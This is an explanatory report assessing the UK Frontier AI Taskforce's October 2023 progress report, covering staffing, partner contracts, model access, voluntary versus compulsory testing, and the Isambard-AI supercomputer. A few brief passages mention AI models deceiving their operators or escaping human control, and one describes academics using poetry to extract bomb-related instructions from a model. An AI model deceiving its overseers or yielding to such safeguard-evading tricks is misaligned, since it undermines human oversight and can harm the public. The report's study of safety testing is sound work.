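# The UK Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, October 2023

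## What was promised and what the report claimed

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a UK government team that set out in 2023 to test the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems for dangerous abilities. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and started with £100 million. "Frontier AI" means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. The Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, published progress reports on 7 September and 30 October 2023. The second came out two days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers. On the summit's last day the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In July 2026, ministers announced in the press release *AI to power change at the heart of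 government* that responsibility for the Institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. They also launched an "AI Taskforce", a separate body that works on economic growth and AI in public services.

### Money, chair and mission

Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023. The team was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Safety was part of the plan but not its main focus. According to the UK government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go into model infrastructure and public service procurement, and would build "sovereign" national capability. Ministers modelled the team on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and separately set aside about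 £900 million for computing.

By June the emphasis had moved to safety. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), on 12 June, Sunak cited the same £100 million as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other government. The New Statesman pointed out the next day that the April announcement had put growth ahead of safety. The shift makes it hard to work out what the testing cost, because Hogarth did not break the sum down in either progress report.

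Hogarth was appointed on 18 June. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. According to the UK government's release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. But DSIT ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce, and the department's most senior civil servant answered for its spending, Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023).

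The new name arrived with that report on 7 September. Ministers said in a written statement on the UK Parliament website, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that they wanted to acknowledge the team's role in evaluating risk at the frontier. The mission still covered safety research, new uses for AI in the public sector, and stronger UK capability in AI. Safety came first, and BusinessCloud reported in September that the Taskforce would build up the other two parts "in the coming months". Both stayed in DSIT when the Institute took over the safety work in November. The AI minister, Viscount Camrose, said in a parliamentary answer of 28 September, Camrose (2023), *Artificial Intelligence*, that the plan did not include building a British rival to the leading models.

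### Why ministers wanted a tester of their own

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its protections hold. The official version is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the Taskforce's successor. Officials there planned to test for four things:

- abilities that would help someone do harm, such as assistance with cybercrime or weapons;
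- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation;
- the strength of safeguards, the protections a developer builds into a model to stop harmful use;
- abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators.

The aim of an evaluation is to understand the system better, not to pass or fail it, and DSIT conceded that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities. In one Taskforce project, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry members for research*, the AI company Faculty was to work out how far large language models raise the capability of a novice who means harm. Researchers call this uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than without it.

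Developers already ran such tests on their own models, and ministers saw that as the problem. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), on 26 October, Sunak argued that companies racing to build the best models quickest should not be marking their own homework. DSIT's paper adds that developers' tests followed no common standard and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. National security was another reason for government testing, since some tests require very sensitive knowledge. The Technology Secretary added in a letter to a House of Lords committee that such tests could have legal consequences for private firms (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

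One expert, in comments the Science Media Centre collected on Sunak's speech, objected that the plans would identify problems but had no mechanism to limit the harm, so firms would still be marking their own homework. The objection is right about the Institute's powers, since DSIT wrote that it would not be a regulator and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Its evaluations would also depend heavily on model access, which rested on pledges. Model access means what a developer lets an outside tester do with a model, from ordinary use to work on its inner parts.

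### The promises

Between April and September 2023 the government and Hogarth made at least five promises definite enough to check.

| Date (2023) | Promise | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | AI pilots in public services | first pilots "expected to launch in the next six months" | UK government |
| 12 June | Access to models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic | "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes" | Sunak |
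| 7 September | A team able to do the testing | "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI" | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 7 September | Resources to match the leading companies | "the same resources to work on AI Safety" | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 7 September | A much larger team | "scale up the team by another order of magnitude" | Frontier AI Taskforce |

Hogarth gave no date for the September promises, and the last one is ambiguous. He had just used "order-of-magnitude" to describe the rise in his researchers' combined experience from 3 years to more than 50. Another tenfold rise on that measure would mean about 500 years. If he meant the number of people, the target can't be calculated because he gave no headcount.

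The access promise is harder to pin down because its wording kept changing. In June, Sunak's phrase was "early or priority access". Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted at the time that it was unclear what the companies would share. By 7 September Hogarth was writing that they had "already committed" to "deep model access", and on 26 October Sunak said they had "already trusted" Britain with privileged access. Four days later Hogarth described a June commitment to "early and deeper access" which the Taskforce was still working to secure. "Early" refers to when a tester gets access, and "deep" to what the tester can do with the model. A tester with early access may be able to do no more than type questions into an unreleased model, while a tester could have deep access to a model that went on sale months ago. Sunak and Hogarth could both have been right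 in late October if some companies had given limited access to some models, but neither gave enough detail to tell.

### The October report

Hogarth presented the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) as the kind of regular update that, he said, effective start-ups send to investors. He called the Taskforce a start-up inside government, said it was 18 weeks old, and at one point referred to the report as a blog. The report opens with a list of achievements from the previous seven weeks. It contains no account of spending and no list of missed targets.

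Hogarth's report is a self-assessment, since he chaired the Taskforce and it was functionally part of DSIT. Yet his *Frontier AI Taskforce* page (2023) on GOV.UK carries the heading "Independent report". GOV.UK's guide *Publications* reserves that heading for reports that the government commissions and non-government organisations write, and tells staff not to use it for reports written by the government. An official cheat sheet, *Content formats* (2013), already defined independent reports as the work of non-governmental bodies. Someone may have chosen the label because Hogarth came from outside Whitehall. The report is good evidence of what the Taskforce said it would do, but weaker evidence of what it had done. The passages where Hogarth admits that something is unfinished deserve more trust than the rest, since he had no reason to understate his progress.

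By Hogarth's account, the Taskforce had met its staffing promise. He wrote that the research team had tripled its capacity and now had 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI research, up from 50 in September and from a single researcher with 3 years in June. He announced two recruits. Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of highly advanced AI. The opening list also puts Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, under "recruited", but Hogarth later wrote that she "will be working with the Taskforce" on safety infrastructure and social harms. The Taskforce was still hiring. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described two vacancies, for a senior research engineer and for a senior software engineer who would build the team's internal tools.

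By Hogarth's account, the Taskforce had kept its promise on partners. Its network had reached 11 organisations. Two were new that day: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenMined, which builds software for giving researchers controlled access to data and models. Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific had joined earlier in October. The government called their agreements "new contracts" in an update that survives in the North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). The other six had joined in September. Hogarth did not give the value or length of any agreement.

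The testing depended more on the promise of model access than on any other, but the report's opening list of achievements does not mention access. In the body of the report, Hogarth wrote only that the Taskforce had been working with the companies since June to secure it.

The report's opening list credits the Taskforce with supporting DSIT and the University of Bristol in "establishing" Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for public research. The machine had not yet been built. Later in the report, Bristol "will soon host" it, and it will be among Europe's most powerful "when built". Hogarth still concluded, in the present tense, that these strides "fundamentally change" what the Taskforce's researchers can take on. In its later summary of the *Second progress report*, the AI Safety Institute dropped the future tense and wrote that the team had "helped establish the UK's fastest supercomputer".

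The research programme was prepared, but its results were still to come. Hogarth promised 10-minute demonstrations on the first day of the summit, covering misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. He expected them to be the most compelling presentation of frontier risks by any government so far, a claim nobody could check. He said their purpose was to raise awareness. A demonstration can do that with one striking example, whereas an evaluation has to show how often a model does something and under what conditions.

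Hogarth did not name any model that the team had tested or report any test results. He also did not mention the public service pilots, although ministers' six-month deadline for launching them had passed on 24 October.

He expected a handful of companies to finish training markedly more capable models in the first half of 2024, and wanted independent assessment of new models both before and after release. That effectively gave the Taskforce a deadline of two to eight months to become able to carry out such assessments. Ministers launched the Institute three days later. According to the UK government's release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first task was to put in place the processes and systems for testing models before release, so these were not yet in working form.

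### Four steps from announcement to finding

Words like "partnered", "supported" and "secured" can cover anything from a phone call to a finished product. Each claim is therefore worth checking against four questions, in this order:

1. Did someone announce it?
2. Did the government sign a contract for it, or hire the person?
3. Did the team's researchers actually use it, or did the person start work?
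4. Did it produce a finding that others could check?

Evidence that the Taskforce reached one step does not show that it reached the next, since a government can announce a supercomputer years before anyone runs an experiment on it. The Taskforce was meant to create state evaluation capacity, which is a government's own ability to test frontier models, with the staff, methods, access and computing to do it and findings it can act on. This capacity begins at the third step. The fourth step is a strict standard for work that touches national security, because some results will stay secret for good reasons. If there is no evidence for the fourth step, outsiders cannot confirm the work, but it may still have been done.

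Jade Leung's recruitment, which Hogarth announced on 30 October 2023, is an easy case. In its May 2024 progress report, the AI Safety Institute confirmed that she had joined in October 2023 and had since become its Chief Technology Officer, so the claim passes the second and third steps. Whether it passes the fourth depends on what her team went on to publish. Model access had reached only the first step by 30 October, according to Hogarth's wording that day.

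## Checking the staff and partner figures

Hogarth's staff and partner figures are easier to check than most of his claims because hiring and buying leave records. Both are reasonably accurate as counts, but they are weaker as evidence of testing capacity. The staff figure adds up experience from past careers, and the partner figure counts every organisation equally, regardless of how much it did.

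### 150 years of experience

Hogarth wrote in the October report that his hardest task had been persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Pay in the field had "ballooned" and the Taskforce could not match it. He asked readers to judge his progress by the total years of frontier AI experience in the research team. Hogarth's *third progress report* (February 2024) calls this total the team's "core KPI", or main performance measure.

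| Date | Total years of experience | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 50 | not given |
| October 2023 | 150 | not given |
| January–February 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | not given | over 30 |
| June 2026 | not given | over 100 "technical staff" |

Counting total years of experience has some merit, because it can show that a team that can't compete on salary has still attracted experienced people, which a headcount alone would not. But the October report gives no headcount, so "tripled the capacity of our research team" means only that the total rose from 50 years to 150. One person with 20 years of experience adds as much to that total as ten people with two years each, though ten people can run many more tests. Hogarth also didn't define frontier experience or explain how he counted people who worked for the Taskforce part-time.

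The February figures give 23 researchers a combined 168 years of experience, or about 7 years each. If the average was the same earlier, the Taskforce had about 20 researchers in October and 7 in September. By this rough estimate, the team grew quickly but was still small for work that ranged from cybersecurity to social harms.

Growth in total experience then slowed, from 100 years in the seven weeks before the October report to 18 years in the three months after it. Some of those 18 years may not come from hiring, since 20 people who stay in their jobs for three months gain 5 years of experience between them. Hogarth explained the slowdown by saying he had used the months after the summit to consolidate the team around a core research plan. His September promise to grow by "another order of magnitude" could be read as a target of 500 years, and by January 2024 the total was a third of that.

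The low starting point also makes the rise look steeper than it was. The only researcher in June 2023 was Nitarshan Rajkumar, the Technology Secretary's AI policy adviser, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). DSIT had no testing team then, so almost any hiring would have multiplied the figure.

### Headcount and named people

In May 2024 Hogarth reported over 30 technical researchers but gave no total for their years of experience, which he had called the core measure three months earlier. Headcount is more useful for judging how much testing a team can do, but without a new total for experience, nobody can extend the original series.

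In February Hogarth had set a target of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. The team grew by about two researchers a month between February and May, and at that pace it would have ended the year with about 45. It is unclear whether hiring sped up enough to meet the target on time. The team did pass it later. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff, though that category may be wider than "technical researchers". If those 100 people average at least 5 years of experience, the team has also passed 500 years of combined experience.

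Among the named recruits, Jade Leung stayed, and she is now Chief Technology Officer and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Rumman Chowdhury's role ended within about three months. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that he and Chowdhury had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could focus on other projects. He described her as having been "announced as a Research Director in October", although the October report doesn't give her that title. He thanked her for support and advice, so she contributed something, but the October report overstated what the Taskforce had gained by including her in its opening list of achievements.

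David Krueger, an assistant professor who had helped to set up the Taskforce, also left by February, after six months, to return to academia and advocacy. Hogarth announced at the same time that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, were joining Yarin Gal as research directors. Irving is now the Institute's Chief Scientist, and Summerfield is still a research director. The senior team was therefore stronger in 2024 than in October 2023, despite losing two people who had helped to launch the Taskforce.

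### The 11 partners

The count of 11 partners is correct. Nine were already public: ARC Evals, Advai, the Centre for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Redwood Research and Trail of Bits. Apollo Research and OpenMined brought the total to 11.

Hogarth said Apollo, one of the two new partners, was helping the Taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems. Apollo specialised in deceptive behaviour, where a model appears to follow its developers' aims while pursuing others. He said the other new partner, OpenMined, would build technical infrastructure for governments and research organisations to work together on safety research.

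The government had described three more tasks on 18 October, in an announcement that the technology news site SystemTek republished:

- **Gryphon Scientific**, an American consultancy with experience in public health and biodefence, was to assess whether large language models could drive rapid progress in the life sciences. The question covers benefits as well as dangers, since a model that speeds up legitimate biology may also help someone with harmful aims.
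- **Advai**, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, was to research the vulnerabilities of frontier models. This is work on robustness, meaning how well a system holds up when someone tries to make it fail.
- **Faculty**, besides its study of uplift to novices, was to consider how future systems might increase that uplift. The company had worked for the government for nearly a decade, on projects that included a COVID-19 early warning system for the NHS.

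Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, was to develop structured tests of models' cyber abilities, according to its contracts. The October report names the other five partners, which had relevant specialisms, but doesn't say what they had agreed to deliver. ARC Evals tested models for dangerous abilities, and RAND is a policy research institute. Redwood Research and the Centre for AI Safety carried out safety research, while the Collective Intelligence Project worked on public involvement in decisions about AI.

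Hogarth also blurred the line between partners and staff by crediting "our research team and partners" jointly with hundreds of papers at top conferences. One of his three examples, on drawing up principles for AI systems with public input, linked to the website of a partner, the Collective Intelligence Project. A partner's publications show that the Taskforce had good contacts, but not that it had those skills in-house.

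### The 2023 contracts

Four of the 11 partners have known contracts from 2023, and DSIT published the details on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's website for public contracts. A direct award is a contract a public body gives to one supplier without competition. A framework call-off is an order under an existing agreement with approved suppliers, and it may involve a small competition.

| Supplier | Value | Dates (2023) | Award method on record | Source |
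|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | £164,700 | 24 July–21 August | Framework call-off | Contracts Finder |
| Faculty | £487,325 | 5 September–3 November | Direct award | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | £406,100 | 18 September–30 October | Framework call-off (disputed by a second notice) | Contracts Finder |
| Gryphon Scientific | £52,776 | 21 September–20 November | Direct award | Contracts Finder |
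| Advai | £122,870 | 25 September–20 November | Direct award | Contracts Finder |

The five contracts total £1,233,771, or about 1.2% of the Taskforce's initial £100 million. Just over half of the contract money went to two American companies, Trail of Bits and Gryphon.

These contracts show that most of the claimed partnerships with known terms passed the second step, a signed agreement. None of the contracts lasted more than nine weeks. Trail of Bits' second contract ended on the day Hogarth published his October report, and Faculty's ended the day after the summit. Advai and Gryphon had until 20 November, 18 days after the summit closed, although ministers had said that the findings would feed into presentations at the summit. Hogarth's report presents all 11 partners as a standing network and mentions none of these end dates.

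The October announcement also wrongly presented Faculty as a partner gained since the progress report of 7 September. DSIT had signed Faculty's contract on 5 September. When ministers announced the work, Faculty had about two weeks left to finish it.

On 6 October, DSIT published two conflicting notices for the second Trail of Bits contract. The Contracts Finder notice lists it as a framework call-off. The other, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), records the same sum and supplier as an award without competition, on the ground that only Trail of Bits could do the work. If the second notice is right, direct awards made up £1.07 million of the £1.23 million.

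The other seven partners have no known contract in their own names from 2023. They may still have worked with the Taskforce, because a partner could have worked unpaid, received a grant or a sum too small to publish, or been paid through another organisation.

### The 2024 contracts

In February 2024 Hogarth reported that the network had doubled to over 20 organisations. By then the Institute had started a new round of buying, recorded on Contracts Finder (2024) and in a notice from DSIT (2024). All seven contracts below were awarded without competition.

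| Supplier | Work | Value | Dates (2024) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safeguards | £255,600 | 1 January–1 April | Contracts Finder |
| Rethink Priorities | Sets of test tasks | £155,012, raised to £232,518 | 8 January–29 March | Contracts Finder |
| Rethink Priorities | Forecasting AI developments | £44,134, raised to £66,201 | 8 January–28 March | Contracts Finder |
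| Faculty | Research on misuse and safeguards | £1,054,475 | 11 January–11 April | Contracts Finder |
| Gryphon Scientific | Analysis and research | £267,618, raised to £392,487 | 15 January–8 April | Contracts Finder |
| FutureHouse | Biology evaluations | £235,084 | signed 18 January | DSIT |
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and advice | £195,434, raised to £293,151 | 1 February–25 April | Contracts Finder |

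These come to about £2.53 million, twice the 2023 total. Three of the four suppliers from 2023 returned and together received £1.70 million, up from £1.11 million the year before. Gryphon's new contract was worth more than seven times its first. Advai has no known follow-on contract from this period.

During the spring, DSIT raised the value of four of the seven contracts by 50% each (measured in dollars for Gryphon, whose contract was in that currency). The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which then governed procurement, allowed a buyer to add at most 50% to a contract on grounds such as unforeseen need. DSIT did not cite that rule in the notices, but four increases of the same size suggest that officials extended these contracts as far as they thought they could without starting a new procurement.

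### Apollo Research and Rethink Priorities

Apollo Research is missing from both tables, although it reported after its first year that the Institute had contracted it to build evaluations of deceptive abilities (Apollo Research, 2024). The Rethink Priorities contract for test tasks may be the missing agreement, because Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, was Apollo's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established non-profit that handles money and legal agreements for a project without its own charitable status.

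The timing fits, since Apollo reported two commercial contracts in the year to 29 May 2024 and Rethink's ran from January to March. The work fits too. DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* justifies the award on the grounds that, for technical reasons, only Rethink Priorities could supply the work, which is easier to understand if Rethink was acting for a specialist testing group.

But DSIT named Apollo in neither notice, and Rethink's name alone is weak evidence of Apollo's involvement. Rethink's forecasting contract, which began on the same day, is for a different kind of work. DSIT's *Private Capture the Flag Evaluations* (2024), an order form from December 2024, lists a firm called Crystal Peak as the subcontractor on another set of Rethink evaluations. The £232,518 therefore probably paid for Apollo's work, but this is unproven. The evidence for the partnership itself is stronger.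 Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that the partnership had expanded by December 2024, when Apollo was preparing to leave its sponsor.

### Contracts without competition

The practical case for direct awards in 2023 is strong. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department had one researcher and the summit was due in early November. A full competition could have taken up much of the time between. Few organisations had tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and the Taskforce could not pay market rates to hire their staff. The sums were modest, and the short contracts limited the loss if a supplier did poor work.

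*AI Safety Research Services*, DSIT's award notice for Faculty's first contract, cites a rule that lets a public body skip competition when only one supplier can do the work for technical reasons and no reasonable alternative exists. The regulations have a separate ground for extreme urgency, which DSIT did not use. Officials wrote that Faculty had "a unique capability" but did not say what it was, so outsiders cannot judge whether the claim was true. Price was the stated criterion for the award, but there was only one bid and so no other price to compare.

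DSIT gave the same reason in January 2024, when it no longer had a summit weeks away. It did so for Gryphon in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024) and for Trail of Bits in *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). It also gave this reason for FutureHouse, so two suppliers of biological research were each supposedly the only one that could do their work. Both claims could be true because the tasks were different, but a buyer can make almost any specialist look unique by describing the task narrowly enough.

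By 2025 there was clearly a market for this work. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 suppliers, 13 of them small or medium-sized firms, bid for a contract worth up to £5 million. Officials gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%, and Rethink Priorities' British arm won. The field was much younger in 2023, and early contracts may have helped to create some of these suppliers, so 18 may not have existed then. Still, the number of bidders weakens the case for continuing with direct awards after the first rush. The direct awards of autumn 2023 look defensible because time was short and suppliers were scarce, but those of January 2024 needed a fuller explanation than DSIT gave.

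### Bought-in skills and lasting capacity

Trail of Bits, Faculty and Gryphon each had a gap of about two months between their first and second contracts. If the Taskforce had relied on them to test models, part of its testing ability would have lapsed soon after the summit. Their return in January shows that the government wanted their work for more than the summit, and that the Institute still needed outside help.

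That need continued as the staff grew. In April 2024 DSIT gave the consultancy Capgemini a £4.5 million contract, running to March 2025, to help the Institute find AI specialists (Contracts Finder, 2024). In October 2024 it set up a £2.3 million fund for outside evaluations because the Institute wanted to "massively increase" the number it had (Contracts Finder, 2025). Faculty returned a month later on a £298,630 contract to analyse the security of selected commercial AI systems for the Institute's safeguards team. The contract notice describes Faculty as a significant strategic collaborator (Contracts Finder, 2024).

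A government can use outside suppliers and still have its own capacity to evaluate AI if its staff can choose the tests, run them and understand the results. After its first year, the AI Safety Institute said it had the expertise, tools and infrastructure to run several testing exercises at once. The growth from 23 technical researchers to more than 100 technical staff makes that believable. The October 2023 team was in a weaker position, with perhaps 20 researchers and outside contracts about to expire. It is harder to establish what the Institute kept from those first contracts, because DSIT did not state in its notices who owned the tests or whether government staff could run and update them after the suppliers left.

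## Checking access to models and computing power

The Taskforce could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Hogarth's wording weakened from "already committed" in September to still working "to secure" access in October because the formal agreements were not finished. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that the three leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had agreed to give access. Officials were still negotiating the agreements, which he called "very complex documents" because of the commercial, security and intellectual property concerns involved.

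The September wording therefore described an agreement in principle. Some access had begun by 8 November, since Clifford said the team was getting models in the form the public would have. In September, Hogarth had expected deeper access that would let his researchers fine-tune models and study their inner workings. Clifford said the government had not asked for model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's output, because it did not need them for the planned tests.

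### Levels of access

How deep the access goes determines which questions a tester can answer.

| Level | What the tester can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Put questions to the model as a customer would | What a typical user can get, and which harmful requests the safeguards block |
| Safeguards removed | Use the model with its filters or refusals switched off | The most the model can do, including what someone might get by defeating the safeguards |
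| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen data | Whether someone could add a dangerous skill or train away the refusals |
| Inspection of internals | Study the weights and the activity inside the model | Possible causes of its behaviour, including signs of hidden abilities or deception |

A model can look safer in ordinary use than it is, because people find ways around its safeguards. Academics in Italy used poetry to get bomb-related instructions from one model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A tester who can switch the safeguards off does not need such a trick. In July 2026 the Institute turned off developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most that two models could do, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Results obtained this way are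 less useful for predicting what an ordinary customer could do.

In 2023, Clifford said that governments should at least test a model in the form the public will get. They could test a chatbot as a chatbot, but would need the full model if the developer planned to let anyone download it. The weakness of this rule is that developers can change their plans after the test. Clifford mentioned that two days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced it was making fine-tuning easier for customers.

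He also described "logging-free access", under which developers would not use the testers' questions in future models. This matters for national security work because the questions may reveal what officials know about weapons or cyberattacks.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023 the UK government published *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement on the summit's testing session. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies, presumably treating Google and Google DeepMind as one.

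The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that new models should undergo rigorous assessment before and after release, and that developers have a responsibility to test them for safety. Governments recognised their growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of models developed "within their countries", which for OpenAI or Anthropic means the United States. Other governments remained responsible for protecting their citizens from models released in their own countries, but gained no right to test them.

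The word "access" does not appear in the statement, and no company undertook in it to give Britain an unreleased model.

Ministers and officials described the outcome in stronger terms. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. In the same press release, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic welcomed the Institute, but neither promised it access to a model. Clifford told MPs the statement showed that the companies had agreed to provide access for pre-deployment testing, but its text does not go that far. He also said that the agreement was non-binding and that the companies could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

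The stronger version persisted in accounts of the summit. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) describes a commitment in its headline but calls the agreement non-binding in the article. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, later said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to the Institute, as quoted in UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

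In the published text, the companies endorsed the principle of government testing before release. A developer that later kept a model from the Institute might have acted against the spirit of the statement, but would not have broken any of its written terms. Some companies may have promised more in private, in the June talks or in the agreements being negotiated that autumn.

### What the Institute received

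Hogarth reported in February 2024 that testing had begun. In the Commons on 17 April, Clark asked whether the Institute had received the new models that developers were about to release. Donelan replied that it was testing models both before and after release, but she would not say which ones, calling the information "highly commercially sensitive" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed testing before release, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so. Both accounts could be true, since testing a single Google DeepMind model before release would have been enough to support Donelan's answer.

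Clark's committee took up the report in May, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). MPs did not find that companies had withheld models. They were concerned by "suggestions" that this had happened, and wrote that if true it would undermine the Institute's mission. They asked the government to:

- name the models the Institute had tested before release, and summarise the tests and findings;
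- report whether developers had made changes as a result, or had refused to;
- name the models the Institute could not get, and any developer that had refused access, with its reasons.

The committee published the reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months later and after a change of government (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2025). Sunak had announced the access 19 months earlier. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, ministers said many details of the Institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive and that they could not publish them. A summary by the law firm Wiggin, also titled *Governance of AI*, adds that work was continuing on securing access agreements for testing before and after release.

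Commercial secrecy is a good reason not to discuss a model before its launch, but a weaker reason for refusing to confirm months afterwards that the Institute had tested it. Ministers continued to refuse into 2026. In January of that year, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same early access as Google DeepMind had for its Gemini 3 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gave no "running commentary" on such matters.

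Narayan was more open six months later. According to eWeek, he told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the Institute was getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Sunak had named the same three companies in June 2023, so the pledge was being met by July 2026. Narayan did not mention Meta or xAI, which also took part in the Bletchley session, but that does not prove that either refused.

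The number of models tested is less informative because the two reported totals do not separate early tests from tests of models already on sale. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* gives the Institute's first-year total as 16, and Narayan put the total at over 30 in October 2025.

Access had also become deeper by autumn 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI were letting British and American government testers work closely on their safeguards. Whittaker calls this "deep system access" in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work as voluntary.

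In September 2026 the White House interrupted the arrangement by asking American developers to keep new models from the Institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Access resumed after 17 days. A presidential order earlier that year had been a warning, since it provided for the US government to preview some models before any other trusted partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains. British access therefore depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

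### Voluntary or compulsory access

No British law requires developers to give the Institute their models. In the January 2025 reply, ministers planned binding requirements for the few companies that build the most powerful systems. They also promised to put the Institute on a statutory footing, but described this as strengthening its role in "voluntary collaboration", not as giving it the power to demand models. An MP asked about compulsory testing in June 2025, and the minister Feryal Clark answered in July that legislation would come. It had not come by 18 November 2026, when MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

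The main argument for a voluntary system is that Britain has little bargaining power. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued in December 2026 that Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed a law alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he also said Britain needs this technology to deal with the security risks it creates. Making the AI Security Institute a regulator would also threaten its standing as an independent technical body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. Developers may well show more to a research partner than to an official who can penalise them. In October, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking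 to mandate requirements".

Supporters of compulsion answer that a company with a worrying model has the most to lose from an outside test, so a voluntary system works least well when testing is most needed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that goodwill does not guarantee action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about a risk. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called in December for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). A separate regulator would largely meet the objection about trust, since the AI Security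 Institute could remain a technical adviser.

Reynolds is right that Parliament has limited reach. In September 2026 a British law might have delayed the sale of an untested model in Britain, but it could not have made an American company defy the White House. His warning is a weaker argument against a narrow duty to allow tests before release. The three companies on Narayan's list already allow such tests, so the duty would add little burden for them. It would mainly affect developers that do not cooperate, and would protect access if the three companies changed their minds.

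### Isambard-AI

Hogarth argued that Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer, would narrow the "compute divide" between companies and public researchers. Construction of the main site began on 3 June 2024 in an empty car park (University of Bristol, 2025).

The university had a small first phase ready that summer, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, switched on the full machine on 17 July 2025, more than 20 months after Hogarth's report (University of Bristol, *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*, 2025). Hogarth had expected the next major models in the first half of 2024, so the full machine came a year too late to help the Taskforce prepare for them.

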